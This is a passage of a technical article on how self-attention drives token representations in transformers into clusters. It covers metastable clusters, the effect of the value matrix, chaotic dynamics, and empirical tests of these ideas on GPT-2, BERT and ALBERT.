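| Energy | One value per query | One value for the whole text |
| Usual end state | Near one pattern, a group or all of them | All tokens at one point |
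| "Metastable" | A stable fixed point near the average of a group | Several clusters that last a long time and then merge |

In the particle model, almost every starting arrangement converges to a single point in three or more dimensions and at any β. The theorem behind this result originated in research on synchronisation and does not give the speed of convergence. Geshkovski and colleagues proved that convergence is exponential if the tokens start in random directions and d is at least n, but the rate they guarantee becomes extremely small as β grows.

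### Why clusters last before they merge

Two tokens are enough to show the slow phase. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between them, the equation of motion becomes

dρ/dt = 2(1 − ρ²) / (1 + exp(β(1 − ρ))).

The quantity β(1 − ρ) is the lead in score that each token has when it attends to itself. When this lead is large, each token attends almost only to itself and hardly feels the other. The same equation describes two tight clusters of equal size. It gives these times for two perpendicular clusters to reach a cosine of 0.9:

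| β | Time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 17 |
| 8 | 194 |
| 20 | about 12 million |

If each layer adds the full weighted average, one unit of time corresponds roughly to one layer. At β = 8, the equivalent value for a typical head with 64-entry keys, two tokens with a cosine similarity of 0.9 reach 0.99 in 1.4 units. Groups therefore tighten within a few layers, while perpendicular groups would need about 200 layers to merge.

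Geshkovski and colleagues saw these two speeds in simulations but could not explain them mathematically. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) reviews later results that explain them. If the tokens start in well-separated groups, each group tightens within a time proportional to β, and the groups then persist for a time that grows exponentially with β.

At large β, the closest pair of clusters merges first while the others hardly move. At β = 8, clusters with a cosine of 0.5 approach each other about twice as fast as clusters with a cosine of 0.4, according to the two-cluster equation. At β = 20, they approach 6.6 times as fast. The energy stays nearly flat for long periods between mergers and jumps up at each merger. During the flat periods, the tokens are near saddle points of the energy, so they eventually move away. In the single-head account, by contrast, a state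 that reaches a metastable fixed point stays there.

The number of clusters grows with β. Rigollet points out that the equation of motion matches an older clustering algorithm, blurring mean-shift, which moves data points towards the peaks of a smoothed density and recomputes the density as they move. For random points on a line, the expected number of peaks grows roughly as √β, up to a logarithmic factor. A separate calculation for tokens that start almost evenly spread also gives √β. Quadrupling β would therefore roughly double the number of clusters. Neither result predicts how many clusters a language model should have.

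The position of the normalisation step also affects how fast tokens cluster. For tokens at equal angles, the gap 1 − ρ shrinks as e^(−2t) if normalisation follows attention, as in the equation above, but only as 1/t² if it comes before attention, as in GPT and Llama models. At t = 10, these expressions are about 0.000000002 and 0.01. Simulations of a transformer with random weights showed the same contrast.

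### Many tokens and sharp attention

Gao, Yang and Chen (2026) found conditions under which the clusters never merge in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*. Each discrete layer of their model adds 70% of a token's old vector to 30% of the weighted average of the other tokens, then scales the result back to length √d. The scores are the inner products multiplied by β/√d, and the number of dimensions d equals the number of tokens N.

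Suppose the tokens form tight clusters. For cluster a, with n_a tokens, let Δ_a be 1 minus its largest cosine with any other cluster. Gao and colleagues call this the overlap gap. The share of attention that goes to other clusters is at most

((N − n_a)/(n_a − 1)) exp(−β√d Δ_a).

For pairs of tokens with a gap of 0.5 and β = 1, this bound is 0.01% when N and d are both 1,024, and less than one part in ten billion when both are 4,096. The number of competing tokens grows in proportion to N, but the exponential factor shrinks much faster. In the limit of infinitely many tokens, each cluster attends only to itself, and the arrangement is a fixed point. Such a fixed point can consist of a few large clusters or thousands of pairs.

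With finitely many tokens, tokens in different clusters still attend to each other somewhat, and the clusters slowly merge. Their lifetime grows exponentially with β√N Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. The long-run outcome therefore depends on the order of the limits. The tokens can end in a single cluster if time goes to infinity first, but the clusters remain if the number of tokens goes to infinity first.

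These fixed points exist at every positive β, but tokens that start in random directions do not always reach them. Below a threshold value of β, attention stays broad and the tokens collapse towards one direction. Just above it, one large cluster forms alongside many tiny ones. At still higher β, only small, widely separated clusters remain. The threshold stays finite as N grows because slightly similar tokens attend more to each other, which makes them even more similar.

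The result depends on d, the number of entries in each key, growing with the number of tokens. If d stays fixed, so does the largest possible lead in score, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the same sharp clustering. A trained head has the same d for every text, so longer texts do not bring it closer to this limit.

### How the value matrix changes the end state

In all these models, attention can only pull tokens together. A learned value matrix can also push them apart or rotate them. Altafini (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, studied the update

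x_i(new) = normalise(x_i + η V Σ_j A_ij x_j),

where V is the value matrix and η sets the strength of attention relative to the residual connection. The main analysis assumes that V is symmetric and that its largest eigenvalue λ_1 is positive.

The update has four kinds of equilibrium:

- All tokens are at one point.
- The tokens split between two opposite points.
- The attractions on each token cancel out.
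- The tokens form clusters that are not opposite each other.

The main attractor is a single point along the eigenvector for λ_1. A single point along any other eigenvector is unstable. Some states with two opposite groups are also stable, so even this simplified system can have more than one attractor.

For uniform attention, Altafini also derived how fast tokens approach the main attractor. Near it, each layer multiplies the differences between tokens by 1/(1 + ηλ_1), where λ_1 is the most positive eigenvalue, which may not be the largest in absolute value. If ηλ_1 is 0.25, the factor is 0.8, and about 7% of the original differences remain after 12 layers.

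ALBERT, a relative of BERT, is a natural test case because it applies the same weights at every layer. Altafini ran the simplified update with ALBERT's learned attention weights, combining all the heads and omitting the feed-forward network. The tokens converged to one point along the predicted direction. The learned attention weights can therefore produce collapse by themselves, but this test does not show whether the full model collapses.

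### Clusters that never come to rest

The energy argument requires the combined query-key matrix to be symmetric and equal to the value matrix, but standard training imposes neither condition. In *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, Mireles James (2026) explored what can happen without these conditions, starting with three tokens on an ellipse.

Suppose the tokens lie on a circle and the value matrix has complex eigenvalues a ± iκ, so it rotates vectors. If all three tokens start at the same point, they travel around the circle together forever, completing each turn in time 2π/κ. If a is positive, tokens that start close together converge, and each turn multiplies the small differences between them by exp(−2πa/κ). With a = κ, only 0.2% of a small difference remains after one turn. The query and key matrices and β do not affect this result.

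The tokens in this example form a perfect cluster but never reach a fixed point, so finding tokens close together does not show that their representations have stopped changing.

Other choices of matrices gave strong numerical evidence of chaos. Mireles James then coupled small systems into one with 60 tokens and computed 40 of its Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearby states separate. Of these, 26 were above 0.01, so small differences grew in many directions at once. These systems show what attention can do across layers, but their matrices are hand-picked and their tokens have only two coordinates, so they don't show how trained models usually behave.

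### Clusters in GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT

Geshkovski and colleagues looked for clustering in ALBERT XLarge, using one paragraph from Wikipedia. The cosine similarities between pairs of tokens moved towards 1 over the model's 24 layers, and got closer still when they ran the shared layer up to 48 times.

In 2026, *Part 1*, the first post in a series on the forum LessWrong, extended this test to seven trained models: four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and two sizes of ALBERT. The researchers scaled each token's residual stream vector to length 1 at every layer. They then measured the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9 and the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the tokens span. The main texts were 23 to 489 tokens long.

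Token pairs with high cosine similarity appeared in every model, but in different proportions. After about 24 passes through ALBERT-base's shared layer, twice the usual 12, nearly all pairs exceeded 0.9 and the effective rank had fallen to about 1.4, so the tokens had almost merged into one. In ALBERT-xlarge, fewer than 30% of pairs exceeded 0.9 even after 48 passes, and the effective rank stayed above 55 on long texts. In GPT-2 small, 87–97% of pairs exceeded 0.9 on long texts.

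The researchers also used a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and can leave tokens unassigned. They matched clusters between neighbouring layers by the tokens they shared. For a Wikipedia paragraph in ALBERT-base, they counted about 287 clusters and 57 mergers over 48 passes. The clusters lasted about five passes on average and 27 at most. Some stretches of layers changed little, as one would expect on a plateau, and most tokens kept the same nearest neighbour throughout them.

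The share of high cosines can overstate clustering. Suppose every token's vector combines a shared part of length 3 with an individual part of length 1, and all these parts are perpendicular to one another. Every pair then has a cosine of 0.9, although the individual parts form no groups. The researchers subtracted the average vector when they compared the geometry of neighbouring layers, but not when they counted high cosines. The clustering algorithm's results are better evidence of separate groups, although the researchers set it to accept groups as small as two tokens.

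### Where the trained models differ from the theory

The interaction energy rose overall, but it fell at some layer in every model and for every text. The researchers found these falls at all four values of β they tested, between 0.1 and 5. They were still rerunning the analysis with a threshold that excludes rounding errors, which matter most at large β.

They suspect that negative eigenvalues of the value matrix push tokens apart. This is plausible, but feed-forward networks also move tokens, and a real layer takes a large step instead of following a smooth path. So the falls rule out the simplest particle model of these networks, but they don't show which component causes the falls.

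*Part 1* also reports that collapse speed follows the spectral radius of the value matrix (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues). The average radius was 3.21 in GPT-2 medium, 1.38 in GPT-2 large and about 0.94 in BERT-base. ALBERT-xlarge, with 2,048 dimensions, collapsed more slowly than ALBERT-base, with 768. The theorem that tokens converge in three or more dimensions makes no prediction about speed, so this result does not refute it, although the post presents it as a refutation.

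Altafini's formula supports the general idea that the value matrix controls how fast tokens cluster. However, the formula depends on the matrix's most positive eigenvalue, which can be much smaller than the spectral radius if the matrix has large negative or complex eigenvalues. The post's estimate that ALBERT-xlarge would need about 75 passes to collapse also has an arithmetic error, because the printed calculation, log(0.9)/log(1.278), equals −0.43. The researchers plan to replace the value matrix with the product of the value and output matrices, which describes what attention adds to the residual stream.

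The evidence for two separate timescales is also provisional. The first version of the test divided the length of a plateau on ordinary text by the number of layers the model took to collapse text made of one repeated token. BERT scored 8.0 because it collapsed the repeated text after one layer, while GPT-2 medium scored 0.45 because it took ten. The researchers concluded that this ratio mixed two unrelated measurements. A corrected version uses the same text for both measurements and divides the time from the first plateau to collapse by the time the plateau took to form, but the researchers had not yet run it.

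GPT-2's causal mask creates a different problem. The researchers treated attention as a network of connections between tokens and measured how easily it splits into separate groups. All of GPT-2's heads appeared to form such groups, but a mask that hides later tokens can produce this pattern whatever the text contains. The researchers therefore withheld judgment on the result until they could compare it with uniform attention under the same mask and with BERT under an artificial mask. This caveat doesn't apply to the clusters in the residual stream.

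### Does training produce the clusters?

The researchers included an untrained ALBERT-base to test whether clustering is learned. According to the post's summary, no clusters appeared in it, but the conclusion lists the result as still pending. In later runs from the same project, however, tokens moved together within a few layers in ALBERT-base and GPT-2 large with random weights, while they stayed farther apart in the trained versions. The energy also rose steadily in the random models, as the theory predicts.

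This agrees with the simulations of Geshkovski and colleagues, in which clusters also formed with random query, key and value matrices. Attention thus tends to draw tokens together even before training. Training seems to slow this process and produce smaller, more separate groups. That would make sense, because a language model could not predict a different next word at each position if all its tokens had the same representation.

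### Stable regions of the residual stream

Researchers have also tested for attractor-like behaviour by changing a residual stream vector and measuring the effect on the model's output. They interpolated in small steps between the vectors a model produced for two different prompts. The output stayed nearly constant over wide stretches, with abrupt changes from one stretch to the next. These stable regions emerge during training and become more distinct as training continues and in larger models. Prompts with similar meanings tend to fall into the same region.

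A stable region resembles a basin of attraction because many starting vectors lead to almost the same output. The later layers could produce this effect by pulling the vectors together, or they could keep the vectors apart and compute an output that barely depends on the difference. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring whether the distance between two vectors shrinks from layer to layer. A stable region also differs from a token cluster, which groups vectors from different positions in the same text rather than alternative vectors at one position.

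### What token clusters imply for a single head

A head's coverage count can reflect the size of a cluster. At the fixed points that Gao and colleagues describe, a token in a cluster of n tokens attends equally to the other n − 1. The coverage count is therefore 1 in a cluster of two and 270 in a cluster of 300, even though in both cases the head returns only the direction the token already has.

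If all tokens had the same vector, their keys would be equal and every head would average over the whole text, apart from any effect of position. So if a head selects a few tokens by their content, its keys must still differ. BERT's middle layers have many selective heads, so its tokens cannot have fully merged by that depth.

Tokens with very similar residual stream vectors can still receive very different attention weights. Any component that all keys share adds the same amount to every score for a given query, so the softmax cancels it. The query and key matrices can then magnify the small differences that remain. A head can therefore select a single token even when the cosine similarity between all tokens is above 0.9.

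Clusters in the residual stream also don't show what any one head did, since every head and the feed-forward network contribute to them. The LessWrong researchers classified individual heads by how well their attention splits the tokens into groups, but those results are provisional for BERT and ALBERT and suspended for GPT-2. Connecting the two theories would require tracking one head's keys through a text's clusters and testing whether removing that head changes the clusters.
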